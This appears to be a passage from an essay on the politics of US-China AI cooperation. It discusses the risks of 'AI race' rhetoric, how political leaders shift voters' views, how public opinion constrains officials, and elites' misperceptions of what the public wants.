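Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous in itself. Even if no race exists, the language makes patient public discussion harder, because people who raise doubts appear to be helping the other side. It can also start a race by persuading each government that the other has already begun one. A real race would reward companies and governments for cutting corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and it might give the winner far too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest presenting AI instead as a shared project for everyone's benefit.

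One could reply that the language describes a real rivalry. The two governments compete over chips, researchers and military uses of AI, and would continue to do so if officials stopped calling it a "race". A government that avoided the subject might also leave its citizens unprepared for real threats, such as the cyberattacks Bessent described. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree, acknowledging that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy.

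But true statements can also be harmful. In the red-button game, for example, an accurate report that the other player is nervous could set off an attack that neither player wanted. Some talk of an AI race also implies more than competition between countries. Only one country can have "global dominance", so a government that makes this its goal has defined the contest as zero-sum, regardless of the economics of AI. It could call China a strong competitor, or even a military threat, without defining the contest that way.

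Claims about who is ahead in a race can also be wrong. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Satellite photographs later showed that the United States was well ahead, but by then the warnings had helped build support for a larger American arsenal.

The case against race rhetoric is also incomplete, because nobody has measured how much the rhetoric adds to the underlying rivalry. Zhang and Dafoe's nationalist article had no reliable effect, but their experiment was a weak test of race rhetoric. No comparable experiment has tested officials, whose reactions matter more to the argument. The events of 2025 and 2026 also count against the strongest version of the argument, because an administration that had announced a race for dominance still agreed to an AI dialogue with its rival. The rhetoric may do more harm to agreements that require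 restraint. Trump gave American leadership as a reason for avoiding guardrails, and a leader who has promised dominance will find it hard to explain to voters why the country should stop at an agreed limit.

### How leaders move voters

People often adopt the positions of politicians they support. In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) tested this outside the laboratory with legislators who told real constituents their positions. Voters' views could move toward a legislator's position even when the legislator gave no arguments for it, and voters did not think worse of legislators who had disagreed with them. The experiments were not about foreign policy, where voters may know less and so rely more on politicians, or may have strong feelings about a particular country.

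Public support for a foreign policy also depends on who proposes it. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks used survey experiments to test the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. They found that leaders known as hawks face less domestic opposition than doves when they seek better relations with an enemy. Voters have more confidence in the policy when a hawk proposes it, and are more likely to see that hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept their advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

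A president who has promised to beat China may be unusually able to win public support for an AI agreement with it, much as an executive gains trust by asking for inspections of the company's own laboratories. But most of Trump's most loyal supporters still preferred to limit China's power after he moved toward engagement, so leaders cannot always change even their followers' views.

An abundance message might work better if it is aimed at leaders rather than the public. Voters who doubt a forecast of enormous wealth could still accept an agreement because a politician they trust supports it. Only the politician would then have to believe the forecast, and politicians can question experts about it and, like the negotiators who corrected their fixed-pie beliefs, ask what the other side is offering. No experiment has tested this approach for AI.

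### How voters limit leaders

Public opinion also influences officials. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a military crisis and varied what they read about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and expected serious political damage if they went against the public. This is some of the best evidence available, because the participants were real legislators and the researchers controlled what they read. Still, the crisis was hypothetical, and a technical agreement on AI would probably get much less public attention than a war.

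The legal form of an AI agreement also affects how much public opinion limits it. A US president can open a hotline or start a dialogue without a vote in Congress. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 of 100 senators can block it. Some of those senators may worry more about their party's most committed voters than about the country as a whole. Most of the cooperation agreed so far did not need Senate approval.

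China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they may still worry about nationalist anger if they appear to give in to the United States. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston used a survey experiment to show that the government could soften public disapproval of backing down in a crisis, for example by accepting United Nations mediation. If that carries over to AI, China's leaders might find a UN agreement easier to defend at home than one that looks like an American demand.

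Politicians can respond only to public opinion as they perceive it, and in foreign policy they often misjudge it. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. On 24 questions, the elites systematically overestimated how isolationist the public was. In an experiment, they also underestimated how much an endorsement from an international organization would change public opinion. The error seems to come mainly from stereotypes about ordinary Americans, since elites did not simply assume that the public shared their views.

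None of those findings is specifically about AI. But if officials make the same mistake about AI, some of them may be avoiding agreements that voters would accept. Showing a senator a good poll might then do more for cooperation than persuading the senator's voters, and it would be much cheaper to test. The mistake could also sustain itself. A politician who expects voters to reject an agreement with China has no reason to argue for one, so supporters never hear the case from a leader they trust.
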